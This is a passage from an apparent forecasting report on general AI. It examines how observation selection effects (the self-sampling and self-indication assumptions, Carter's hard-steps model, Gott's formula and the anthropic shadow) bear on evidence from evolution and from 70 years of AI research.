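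The claim that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce is subject to an observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. A smooth path of small improvements might lead from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, in which case most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. Or workable designs might be so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever develops it. If the universe is big enough, intelligent observers evolve in either case, and all of them will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet.

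### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people should conclude from the fact that they exist. The two leading proposals are the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under SSA, you should reason as if you were a random sample from your reference class, which here means a set of observers rather than past cases. SIA adds that, other things being equal, your existence favours hypotheses with many observers over those with few.

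Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin. If it lands heads, ten people are created in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand people are created in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this but not your room number. Under SSA, heads and tails are still equally likely, because everybody wakes up in a room either way. Under SIA, tails is 100 times as likely, because it creates 100 times as many people.

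You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. This was certain if the coin landed heads but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so under SSA the probability of heads is now 100/101. Under SIA, the discovery cancels tails' earlier advantage, and the two outcomes become equally likely.

Suppose the evolution of intelligence is either easy, happening on one in ten planets with life, or hard, happening on one in a million. A forecaster gives each hypothesis a probability of one half before considering their own existence. If they then treat Earth as a randomly chosen planet with life, intelligence was 100,000 times as likely to evolve here under the easy hypothesis as under the hard one, so they become 99.999% sure that the easy hypothesis is true.

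A follower of SSA whose reference class is "intelligent beings that evolved" stays at 50%. On both hypotheses, every such being comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so finding yourself on one is no evidence either way. This assumes that the universe has enough planets for intelligence to arise somewhere even if it is hard to evolve. A follower of SIA reasons that 100,000 times as many observers exist if intelligence is easy to evolve, and so goes back to 99.999%, the same answer as treating Earth as a random planet.

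SIA would settle the question in favour of Moravec and Chalmers, but many people find it hard to accept. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that people who accept SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ hypothesis is false, even if all the other evidence made that hypothesis a trillion trillion times as likely as its rival. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any positive initial probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us should become certain of it, without any astronomical evidence.

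However, SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution. If intelligence always appeared quickly, few civilizations would arise on a planet as old as ours, and others might have colonized Earth before humans evolved. SSA has a different weakness, since its answers can depend on the reference class. In the coin example, someone who counts only people who know they are in the first ten rooms would stay at 50% after learning the room number.

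Studies of evolutionary timing mostly follow the self-sampling assumption (SSA) in treating our existence as no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. They rely instead on when events in evolution happened.

### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, roughly as long as the Sun keeps a planet habitable. There is no obvious reason for the two timescales to match, since the Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics and the speed of evolution on biology.

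Carter considered three possibilities. If intelligence typically evolves much faster than a star ages, we should have appeared when Earth was much younger. If it typically takes about as long as the star lasts, the match is an unexplained coincidence. If it typically takes much longer, the star dies before intelligence evolves on nearly all planets, and on the few where it does evolve, it often does so not long before the star dies. Carter thought the third possibility was the most likely and concluded that intelligent life is rare.

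He explained the long wait by supposing that evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps. His *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". The mathematics is simplest if the expected wait for each step is much longer than the allowed time.

Suppose a step has a constant chance λ per year of happening, and the planet stays habitable for T years. Given that the step happens within that window, the probability density of its date t is

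λe^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λT)).

If λT is very small, the numerator is close to λ and the denominator is close to λT, so the rate cancels out and the density is about 1/T. A step this difficult, if it happens within the window, is about equally likely to happen at any time in it, and making the step even harder barely changes this. If the expected wait is ten times the window, a step that happens within the window has a 51% chance of falling in the first half. If the expected wait is 10,000 times the window, the chance is 50%. For an easy step, with an expected wait of a tenth of the window, it is 99%.

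If n hard steps have to happen in order, the probability of any particular set of waiting times is nearly proportional to λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ, which is the same however the steps divide the available time. The dates therefore behave like n points dropped at random on a line of length T and numbered from left to right. They divide the line into n + 1 gaps, each averaging T/(n + 1) in length, including the gap between the last step and the end of the window. The steps are therefore evenly spaced on average, even if one is a billion times harder than another.

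Hanson, who developed the model further in the 1990s, compared this to picking locks. In a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote, five locks have expected picking times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and a person has one hour to open them all by trial and error. We hear only about the people who succeed, and in a typical success the locks might have taken 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two shortest times probably belong to the two easiest locks, but the other three are about the same, so nobody could tell from them which lock normally takes 100 hours. Shulman and Bostrom add that a lock with an expected time of a million years would look no different.

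### What timing can reveal

Timing gives some information about the number of hard steps. Given that all n steps happen before Earth becomes uninhabitable at time T, the chance that they are complete by time t is (t/T)ⁿ. With many steps, we would expect to appear very close to that deadline. Carter first assumed that Earth would stay habitable for another five billion years, out of ten in total, which suggested only one or two steps. Climate models now suggest that complex life has about a billion years left. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reports later estimates of four steps and of five or six, and one study in which up to 12 were compatible with the data.

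If 80% of the window had passed when humans appeared, a history with seven hard steps would have had a 21% chance of finishing by then. With 20 steps, the chance would have been about 1%. So we can be fairly confident that evolution did not need hundreds of hard steps.

The model also makes it unlikely that several hard steps happened in quick succession. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about six million years ago. If there were five hard steps in a window of 5.5 billion years, the chance that the last two came within six million years of each other is about 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step separates us from that ancestor.

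We can learn almost nothing about how hard the hard steps were from when human intelligence evolved. Its late arrival is evidence against high rates but does little to distinguish between low ones. The same is true of the 70 years of failure in AI research.

### Did life start easily?

Life appeared early in Earth's history, and some scientists have taken this as evidence that it starts easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011) tested this inference in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*. They assumed that life had a constant chance of arising per unit of time, and they accounted for its having to arise early enough for us to evolve by now.

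If life starts very easily, an early date is almost certain, whereas if it hardly ever starts, its date is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period that would have left enough time for us to evolve. The evidence therefore favours an easy start by a factor of roughly the length of that period divided by the time life took to appear. On the paper's optimistic assumptions, life appeared within 0.2 billion years and could have taken as long as 3 billion, so the factor is 15. On the conservative assumptions, the figures are 0.8 and 0.9 billion years and the factor is only 1.1. Spiegel and Turner reached a factor of 300 only by supposing that life began within ten million years, for which there is no direct evidence.

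With factors this small, the result depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior on the rate made life look common and a uniform prior on the average waiting time made it look rare, almost regardless of the data. Spiegel and Turner preferred a uniform prior on the logarithm of the rate, which has the same shape as the one Sevilla and Erdil derived by ignoring units. Even with the optimistic dates and a lower limit of one origin per trillion years, this prior left a 12% chance that life arises less than once per billion years on average. A lower limit closer to zero would have raised that chance.

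They calculated that finding a second, independent origin of life, on Mars for example, would make it much less likely that life arises at a very low rate. Our existence guarantees that we find life on our own planet, but not that we find a second origin.

Kipping (2020) extended this approach in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* by estimating the time that intelligence needs to evolve together with the rate at which life begins. Spiegel and Turner had tried several fixed values for that time. Kipping assumed that Earth became habitable 4.4 billion years ago and will remain habitable for intelligent life for another 0.9 billion years.

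He then compared a fast and a slow start to life, assuming that intelligence is slow to evolve. If the first evidence of life comes a time t after the start of a window of length T, the evidence usually favours a fast start by a factor of T/(2t). Microfossils from 3.465 billion years ago give a factor of 2.8, and disputed chemical traces in 4.1-billion-year-old crystals give 8.7. If intelligence evolves more quickly than he assumed, the factor rises. It does not depend on a prior for either rate, but it compares only the two extremes.

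The evidence about intelligence was much weaker. The dates rule out very fast evolution of intelligence, since it took billions of years on Earth. They favour very slow evolution over the whole range of possible rates by odds of only about 3 to 2. Kipping also warns that his results describe what would happen if Earth's history ran again, and that other planets may differ.

### How rare does intelligence look?

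Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reached a much stronger conclusion by including more transitions. Their main model has four, dating the origin of life to 3.8 billion years ago, the first complex cells (eukaryotes) to 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction to 1.2 billion and human intelligence to the present. They took the habitable window to have opened 4.2 billion years ago and to last 5.2 billion years in total. For each transition, their prior was uniform on the logarithm of the expected wait, from a few minutes to 10¹⁹ years.

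The table below shows the probability, before and after accounting for the dates, that intelligent life had more than a given chance of evolving within Earth's habitable window.

| Transitions included | Chance above 1%: before | Chance above 1%: after | Chance above 1 in 10¹²: before | Chance above 1 in 10¹²: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 66% | 25% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 51% | 6% |
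| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% | 39% | 1.4% |

The dates rule out short expected waits, because the delays were long. But waits of 10¹² and 10¹⁹ years fit the dates equally well, so the weight given to the longest waits depends only on the prior. If Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had allowed even longer waits, intelligence would have looked even rarer without any new evidence.

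Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked how far the prior would have to change to reverse their conclusion. With four transitions, the prior would have to rule out any expected wait longer than about four billion years to give even odds that intelligent life had more than a 10% chance of arising on Earth. They consider that limit unrealistic, and adopting it does mean assuming most of what it is supposed to show. It is reasonable to conclude that the record fits well with intelligence being very rare. The exact percentages deserve less trust because they depend on an upper limit that the team calls arbitrary.

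Their result also depends on rejecting SIA. When they used the same fossils and dates but weighted each set of rates by how likely it was to produce intelligent life, as SIA requires, the very slow rates disappeared.

### Did evolution have to wait for oxygen?

All these models assume that each step had a constant chance of happening once the previous one was complete. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) challenge that assumption in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Carter had dismissed the idea that intelligence evolves easily, partly because he could not think of a reason for our arrival to have been greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues think the history of Earth's environment provides several such reasons.

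The main example is oxygen, which complex cells and animals both need. The air contained almost none for about the first half of Earth's history. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need a little over half of today's level to live somewhere permanently. Oxygen has stayed that high only for about the last 400 million years, so Earth has been suitable for humans for only about 9% of its history. On this view, intelligence evolved late because the conditions it needed arose late.

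Mills and colleagues also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. Extinction can erase the evidence that a step happened more than once. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this event as unique, until they recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. *Paulinella* has only three known photosynthetic species, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably never have known about them.

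A step can also look unique without having been improbable, because the first success can prevent a second. The first organisms to make oxygen through photosynthesis may have outcompeted any later ones, and humans may have done the same to other species that might have developed similar intelligence.

The usual candidates for hard steps are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. Mills and colleagues accept that this regular spacing makes the hard-steps model more plausible. I think it helps the model less than they suggest, because under the model the steps fall at random times, which are usually less evenly spaced. With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the standard deviation of a gap would be nearly 0.8 billion years.

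The simplest case treats intelligence as a single step. Suppose it could have evolved at any time since Earth became habitable. Using Kipping's dates, our arrival after 4.4 billion years is then more than 4,000 times as likely if the expected wait was enormously long as if it was 400 million years. Now suppose that oxygen made intelligence possible only 400 million years ago, with the same 0.9 billion years left. Our arrival date is then about 1.2 times as likely with the shorter expected wait as with the enormous one. A late window therefore removes the strong evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve, but provides almost no evidence that it is easy.

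Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found something similar when they modelled the emergence of land vertebrates and then of intelligence, with both impossible until oxygen levels were high enough. Fast rates became more plausible, but more than 60% of the probability was still on rates at which intelligent life had less than a one in 10¹² chance.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires the environmental changes to have been likely. If the rise of oxygen was itself a lucky accident, the hard steps would be geological rather than biological. They suggest looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of other Earth-like planets. This evidence would be free of the selection effect because our existence does not depend on what happened there.

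### Traits that evolved more than once

Earth also has evidence of this kind. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which bats use to navigate but humans never needed. Suppose it evolves either on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them. Finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis over the first by 100, even under SSA, because we could have existed without it.

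The same reasoning applies to intelligence in other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still developed large nervous systems, good memories and some use of tools. Crows and elephants also developed impressive abilities separately from our ancestors. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without training. We could exist only if these abilities evolved in our own line, but they didn't have to evolve in these other animals, so they are probably not extremely hard to evolve from that worm-like ancestor.

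In a set of slides, Shulman lists three ways to interpret this evidence under SSA. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist. There may be a hard step between the abilities of a crow or chimpanzee and ours. Or the worm-like ancestor may have had an unusually good kind of nervous system that all its descendants inherited, and we would observe this however unlikely it was.

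Such inherited luck is hard to rule out. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use a family of light-sensitive proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had. Nervous systems like ours may also depend on some obscure feature that evolved only once. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that octopus brains may work in a way that cannot be extended to human-level thought, just as a chess program can beat any human at chess without being a step towards general AI.

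### What remains of the argument for AI

Under SIA, the claim that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve has strong support, but that support comes far more from the rule itself than from biology. Under SSA, the support is moderate at best. Crows and elephants evolved their intelligence independently, so a great obstacle between the first nervous systems and brains like theirs is less likely. The hard-steps model allows at most about one hard step in the last six million years. If most of what AI researchers need to reproduce evolved after the first nervous systems, these are modest reasons to think that reproducing it is not extraordinarily difficult.

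Even then, Moravec and Chalmers also need the claim that what was feasible for evolution is feasible for engineers. Engineers have some advantages. They can run computers on electricity, so they do not have to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells, and they can aim for intelligence, whereas natural selection favors it only when it helps an animal reproduce. But evolution had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms. Shulman and Bostrom note that confidence in engineers needs some basis other than evolution, and that someone with enough of that confidence would not need the evolutionary argument.

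Even if human intelligence depended on a one-in-10¹² accident, AI would not necessarily be hard to build. The accident might have been the origin of life or of complex cells, which programmers don't have to repeat. It would be a serious problem for AI only if it produced the design of brains and engineers had no better way than evolution of finding such a design.

The argument therefore bears on whether general AI is feasible and how difficult it might be, but it gives no date, because nothing in it converts evolutionary time into years of research. Similarly, birds were as good a proof in 1500 as in 1900 that flight was possible, so their existence couldn't show when people would build aircraft. Chalmers's "before long" is an extra assumption, and forecasters who use the computation performed by evolution as an upper estimate for AI must add assumptions about computers and spending to get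 a year.

Knowing that general AI is possible also changes the ten-year forecast little. Under Davidson's central assumptions, a forecaster who became certain of this because human brains exist would raise the chance of general AI within ten years only from 2.3% to 2.6%. A much larger increase would require evidence from evolution that general AI is easier to build than Davidson assumed, and whether evolution provides that evidence depends largely on whether one accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA).

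## Does the fact that we are here to ask distort the record?

Anyone who asks when general AI will arrive is asking before it has arrived, so they will always find no past arrivals. The record is still informative, because nothing guaranteed that the wait would last 70 years. Whether this observation selection effect weakens the evidence depends on contested assumptions. The effect is most serious for general AI that would leave nobody alive to notice it.

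Suppose a woman at a bus stop asks when the next bus will come. She would only ask if it hadn't come yet, but if she has been waiting for an hour, she still has good reason to doubt that buses run every five minutes. In the same way, if the hazard rate for general AI is 1% a year, the probability of 70 years without it is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50%. At 10% a year, the probability is 0.9⁷⁰, or about 0.06%. The 70-year wait is therefore nearly 800 times as likely under the lower rate.

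Monton and Kierland (2006), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, describe a case in which observers learn nothing from a wait. Tourists know that every geyser in a park erupts either for an hour or for many years. A bus takes them to see one start erupting and drives them away a few minutes later. They would have seen the same few minutes in either case, so they have learned nothing about which kind of geyser it is. The 70 years of AI research would be equally uninformative only if they had been certain to pass without success whatever the hazard rate.

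### What a forecaster takes for granted

The forecaster from the start of the report gives equal probability to hazard rates of 10% and 1% a year. In 1956 this person would have put the chance of general AI within ten years at 37%. Their estimate at the end of 2026 should depend on what they treat as known before they consider the 70 years without general AI.

If forecasters take for granted only that they are alive in 2026, the record of 70 failures was not guaranteed. General AI could have arrived in 1980, and they could be living with it now. At a hazard rate of 10%, an arrival before 2026 was almost certain. The 70 failures therefore count in full as evidence, and the ten-year chance of general AI falls to 9.6%.

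They could instead take for granted that they live before the arrival, but not in which year. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), they would reason as a random member of everyone who ever lives before an arrival. If many planets have research programmes like ours and the same number of people ask each year, a fraction h(1 − h)⁷⁰ of all askers live just after the 70th failure, where h is the hazard rate. That is 0.5% of askers at the 1% rate and 0.006% at the 10% rate, so the evidence now favours the lower rate by a factor of 79, a tenth of the earlier factor. The factor falls because the average wait at the higher rate is a tenth as long, so each year holds a larger share of the askers. But the chance of an arrival within ten years rises only to 10.3%. The self-indication assumption (SIA) cancels the tenfold reduction, because it favours rates that produce more askers, and the lower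 rate produces ten times as many.

The forecaster would stay at 37% only if they took for granted that they live 70 years into the research and that general AI has not arrived. The whole record would then already be part of their background knowledge, so it could not change their estimate. Some arguments about extinction do the same thing less obviously.

### Gott's formula

Gott, the astrophysicist whose formula gives the same 12.5% as the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, assumed that observers are at a random position in time. He recalls in a magazine article that he visited the Berlin Wall when it was eight years old and told a friend it had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. He set out the general argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Under the Copernican principle, observers should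 not assume they occupy a special position, and Gott applied this to their position in time.

Suppose you come across something at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so there is a 50% chance that it is between one quarter and three quarters. At one quarter, the remaining time is three times the age, and at three quarters it is a third of the age. For an eight-year-old wall, this gives Gott's range.

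More generally, the remaining time is at least Y times the age whenever the fraction is no more than 1/(1 + Y). The probability of this is also 1/(1 + Y). For the 70-year search for general AI, this gives a 12.5% chance of its ending within ten years, an even chance of its ending by 2096, and a 95% chance that it has between 1.8 and 2,730 years left. (Treating the 12.5% as a chance of arrival assumes that the search ends only in success.)

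Gott's formula and the time-invariant rule agree because they contain the same prior over how long the whole search will take. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that Gott's predictions require a prior density for T proportional to 1/T². Sevilla and Erdil start with a prior for the rate λ that is proportional to 1/λ, and their virtual success multiplies this by λ, which makes it uniform. Under a uniform prior for the rate, the density of the waiting time is proportional to

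∫ λe^(−λT) dλ = 1/T²,

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity. Gott's own Bayesian version, which Monton and Kierland explain, starts with a density of 1/T and multiplies it by another 1/T, the probability density of coming across the search at its present age if its total length is T. So the random moment of observation plays the same part in his calculation as the virtual success does in Sevilla and Erdil's.

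### Why the known age causes trouble

Caves, a physicist, accepts that about half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives, but he objects to Gott applying this to individual things whose age is known. If you walk past a classroom and know only that lessons last an hour, the lesson could be at any point. Once you learn that it began 50 minutes ago, you know it will end in ten minutes, and it would be silly to give it an even chance of lasting another 50.

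Caves argues that people who are unsure of the total length should start with their prior for it, rule out every length shorter than the present age, and rescale the remaining probabilities. Observing at a random moment does not change the result.

Someone who arrives at a random moment is more likely to find a long process in progress than a short one, in proportion to the process's duration, T. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) discusses a bus puzzle that illustrates this. Gaps between buses last 8 or 16 minutes, equally often. A passenger who turns up at random is twice as likely to land in a long gap as in a short one, so the average wait is 6 minutes 40 seconds, rather than the 6 minutes you get by halving the average gap. But a long process, once found, is less likely to be at any particular age, including an early one, in proportion to 1/T. The two factors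 cancel, and Caves thinks the usual Bayesian derivation of Gott's formula goes wrong because it includes only the second.

In 1999 Caves made a list of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and had it notarized. Six were more than ten years old. For each of those six, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age, and gave Gott two-to-one odds. By Gott's formula, each dog had an even chance, so Gott's expected profit on the six bets was $3,000. Gott declined, saying that the formula applied to a dog chosen at random from the list. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

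Gott's reply correctly describes where the formula works, but it also limits what the successful tests can show. In a later paper, Gott reports that his 95% range was right for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993. That is expected for a large group of people at random points in their careers, but it doesn't show that the formula was sensible for a president who had taken office that morning.

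Monton and Kierland defend a more modest claim, that an old process will often outlast a young one. Suppose a visitor who knows nothing about geysers arrives at the geyser park, where one has been erupting for ten minutes and another for years. Few people in that position would be surprised if the first stopped while they watched, but most would be surprised if the second did. The philosopher Elliott Sober would make no prediction until he had data on geysers. Monton and Kierland find this hard to maintain in practice, and think people who know nothing about the timescale may reasonably use Gott's prior. They accept that the prior would be wrong for marriages, because we know a good deal about how long marriages last.

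Caves also allows the formula when there are no identifiable timescales, so he and his critics disagree less than their arguments suggest. General AI has some timescales, such as the median of 75 years for the successful projects on Davidson's list. Davidson's prior already gives a probability to every possible length of the search. Excluding the lengths that 70 years of failure have ruled out gives his 2.6% chance of general AI within ten years. On Caves's view, there is no reason to adjust that figure for when we happen to be asking.

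### When most askers come late

Gott assumes that we are equally likely to be asking in any year of the search. But far more people ask about general AI now than in 1960. If we should treat ourselves as randomly chosen from everyone who asks, we should perhaps spread the probability evenly over askers instead of years.

Suppose the number of people asking each year grows exponentially. The number who have ever asked then doubles in a fixed time too, once growth has gone on for long enough. Whenever general AI arrives, about half of all the people who ever asked about it beforehand will have done so in the last doubling time. A random asker therefore has a 50% chance of living within one doubling time of the arrival. With growth of g per year, the chance that it comes within t years is

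1 − (1 + g)⁻ᵗ.

Davidson estimates that AI research grows 11% a year, which gives a doubling time of 6.6 years and a ten-year chance of 65%. At 4.3%, the growth rate he used for a typical research field, the chance is 34%.

This is Gott's formula with people instead of years as the unit. The estimate stays high even if growth stops. After a long period of 11% annual growth, the people who have asked so far amount to only about 9.6 years' worth at the current rate. Another ten years at that rate would slightly more than double the total, which gives a ten-year chance of 51%.

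When growth is steady, the calculation no longer depends on the length of the wait. Someone who used the 11% figure in 1966 would also have given general AI a 65% chance within ten years, and so would someone in 1976, 1986, 1996, 2006 and 2016. If 65% had been the right chance each time, six misses in a row would have had a probability of about 0.2%. Early askers were bound to be wrong and there were few of them, as a defender could reply, but a forecaster who knows the date is no longer a random asker. Caves's objection to Gott applies here in the same way.

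There is also more than one way to decide who counts as an asker. The numbers of AI researchers, professional forecasters and people who read news about AI have grown at different rates. People may keep thinking about general AI after it arrives, and if they are counted, a random person interested in the subject might not live before the arrival at all. Everyone in the group is certain to live before it only if the group is limited to people who ask beforehand.

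The strongest version of the argument starts with Davidson's prior and divides the probability of each possible arrival date by the total number of people who would ask before then, because you are less likely to be any particular member of a larger group. At 11% growth, this raises the ten-year chance from 2.6% to about two-thirds. It is a form of the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably die out sooner than we would otherwise expect, because we would be unusually early humans if humanity had a long future.

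Whether the reduction is right depends on how a person comes to be in the group. In Burock's example, a forest is equally likely to contain a pack of five wolves or a pack of ten, and you will be shown a wolf either way, so seeing one leaves the odds even. If both packs live in the forest and you spot a wolf at random, it is twice as likely to belong to the larger pack. A long history gets no extra weight if askers are like the wolf you were certain to be shown, and the two-thirds figure stands. If they are like the wolf you happened to spot, a history with many askers gets extra weight, which cancels the reduction and returns the forecast to 2.6%.

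Nobody selected today's askers by either procedure. Burock argues that many such puzzles arise because the selection procedure is missing, and that they would be just as puzzling with marbles in place of people. SSA and SIA each fill the gap with an assumption. Since the two assumptions can give results that differ by a factor of 25 on the same record, it would be rash to let the growing number of askers override evidence about AI research.

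### The anthropic shadow

An event that might kill everyone raises a further problem, because there might be nobody left to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate the risk of such events from past frequencies will systematically underestimate it. Their examples include asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby exploding stars. They call this effect an anthropic shadow, where "anthropic" refers to reasoning about the existence of observers.

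Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption in some period. About 500 have one. Life survives an eruption only 10% of the time, so 50 of those planets still have inhabitants afterwards, along with the 500 that had no eruption. Of the 550 inhabited planets, 50 have an eruption in their past. That is 9%, although the true probability was 50%. If P is the probability of the catastrophe and Q the probability of surviving it, the share of survivors who find one in their past is

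PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

As Q gets closer to zero, so does this share. If nobody can survive the event, every observer finds a record without it, however high P is. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) quotes Ćirković and colleagues as saying that for such events we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". On that view, 70 years without general AI would give us no information about the chance of building one that kills everybody.

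### Thomas's reply

The philosopher Thomas accepts the arithmetic but denies that it gives survivors a reason to raise their estimate. In his view, the calculation leaves out the evidence that survival provides. Long survival suggests that eruptions are rare. Given that life has survived, a particular number of past eruptions suggests a higher rate than the observed one. These two effects cancel, so the observed rate is a fair guide to the true rate.

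A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose a planet's inhabitants find one eruption in the past 11 periods and know that life has only a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. They compare two hypotheses, that the chance of an eruption per period is 1/2 and that it is 1/11.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Hypothesis favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
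| Life survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by a factor of 280 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% | 1/2, by a factor of 3.9 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | 1/11, by a factor of 72 |

Someone who tossed a coin 11 times and got one head would also favour a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance by a factor of 72. The anthropic shadow comes from looking only at the second row. Thomas calls this a form of base-rate neglect, because it ignores how improbable the higher rate already was to someone who knew that life had survived.

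Thomas turns the coin example into the volcano example in three small changes to show that nothing special happens when the observer's own life is at stake. He begins with Jacob, who tosses a coin of unknown bias many times and estimates the chance of heads from the results.

He then adds a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads, and in this series of tosses it never barks. Silence is more likely when there are few heads, but Jacob has already counted the heads. Given that count, the chance of silence is the same whatever the coin's bias, so the dog's silence gives him no further information about the coin. In the same way, survival gives no further information about the eruption rate to someone who has counted the eruptions.

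Next, Thomas replaces Jacob with Jill, who studies eruptions on Earth from Mars, where she is safe from them. Unlike the barking dog, a fatal eruption would reduce the number of people who ever live. Thomas thinks Jill should still reason as Jacob did.

Finally, he turns to Jack, who lives on Earth. Unlike Jill, Jack could not have found that life on Earth had ended. But they can share all their evidence about the eruptions, the survival of life and each other's existence. The only thing they can't share is that he is Jack and she is Jill. Given everything else they know, this is equally likely at every eruption rate, so it can't justify different estimates, and Jack should trust the observed rate if Jill should.

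Thomas also explains why the opposite view is tempting. Suppose Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only large fish. She has learned nothing about whether the pond has small fish, because the net could not have caught them. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its large holes are strong evidence that the pond has no small fish. Although she could not have caught a small fish in either case, what she should believe depends on all her evidence, including what she can infer from the net.

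### Objections and possible replies

Toby Crisford reached much the same conclusion in an earlier online essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*. He imagines that a catastrophe sometimes turns the sky permanently green instead of killing everyone. People with a blue sky have, on average, had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. Yet a blue sky is also more likely when the rate is low, and people who have counted their past catastrophes can ignore the sky's colour when estimating the rate.

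Crisford then considers whether we could treat our own existence as certain, so that survival is never evidence. He describes two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You choose one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If survival taught you nothing, you would have no reason to prefer the same gun for a second round. But a policy of keeping the same gun gives about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while a policy of switching gives about one in 1,000, because it guarantees using the dangerous gun once. A view of evidence that implies these policies are equally good is hard to defend.

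A commenter, Jonas Moss, replied that someone who can only ever see a blue sky should calculate the probability of the record given a blue sky. This treats the colour as a condition for making any observation, so only the bias in the record remains. Moss later added that he no longer endorsed these arguments. The approach is the same as taking for granted that one is alive 70 years into AI research and that general AI has not yet arrived, and it has the same fault of assuming the evidence it should weigh.

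Thomas finds a similar fault in a 2019 study by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall on how often natural events wipe out a species like ours. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the extinction rate is one in 100 million per year than if it is seven in 100,000. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall worried that humans might have needed most of that time to become able to study their own past, which would make their long survival less informative. Thomas replies that we know humans both survived this long and developed this ability in time. Given survival, the chance of developing it in time does not depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels out of the comparison and the factor of a million remains.

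There is no anthropic shadow under SIA, but a follower of SSA can still argue for one. If the universe contains a huge number of inhabited planets, some will have survivors whatever the rate of catastrophe. A follower of SSA could then choose a reference class that contains only observers at the same point in their planet's history. Every member of that class is a survivor, so survival is no evidence about the rate and the bias stays. Crisford accepts that this works but sees no reason to choose such a narrow class, and no clear way to say what "the same point" means on a planet with a different history. With a broader class, survival again counts as evidence about the rate, and a version of the doomsday argument also applies.

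Thomas's reply also needs an assumption about observers that he acknowledges is controversial. If Jacob did not know which person he was, learning it would favour worlds with fewer people. This causes a problem if a coin toss affects the number of people, because learning who he was would then change his beliefs about the toss. Thomas thinks people in ordinary situations should match their beliefs to known chances and not worry about what they would think if they had forgotten who they were. This is a reasonable choice between principles, but followers of SSA can reject it.

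His Martian also watches Earth from the start, whatever happens there. If she had searched the galaxy for a planet with survivors and then studied only that one, her record would be biased, like a diet study that recruits only people who have reached 100. Thomas considers a version of that study and warns against assuming that our situation resembles it. For evolution, the corresponding question was whether to treat Earth as a random planet with life or as one that was certain to have observers. The same question arises for AI research only if failed worlds leave no observers.

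### Arrivals with and without survivors

If general AI would leave people alive, Q is 1 and the share of survivors who find an arrival in their past is P, so there is no anthropic shadow. People in 2026 could have been living with general AI for decades, whether it had made them rich or miserable, and the fact that they aren't is ordinary evidence. Whether the record is distorted depends on whether an arrival would leave anyone who knew it had happened.

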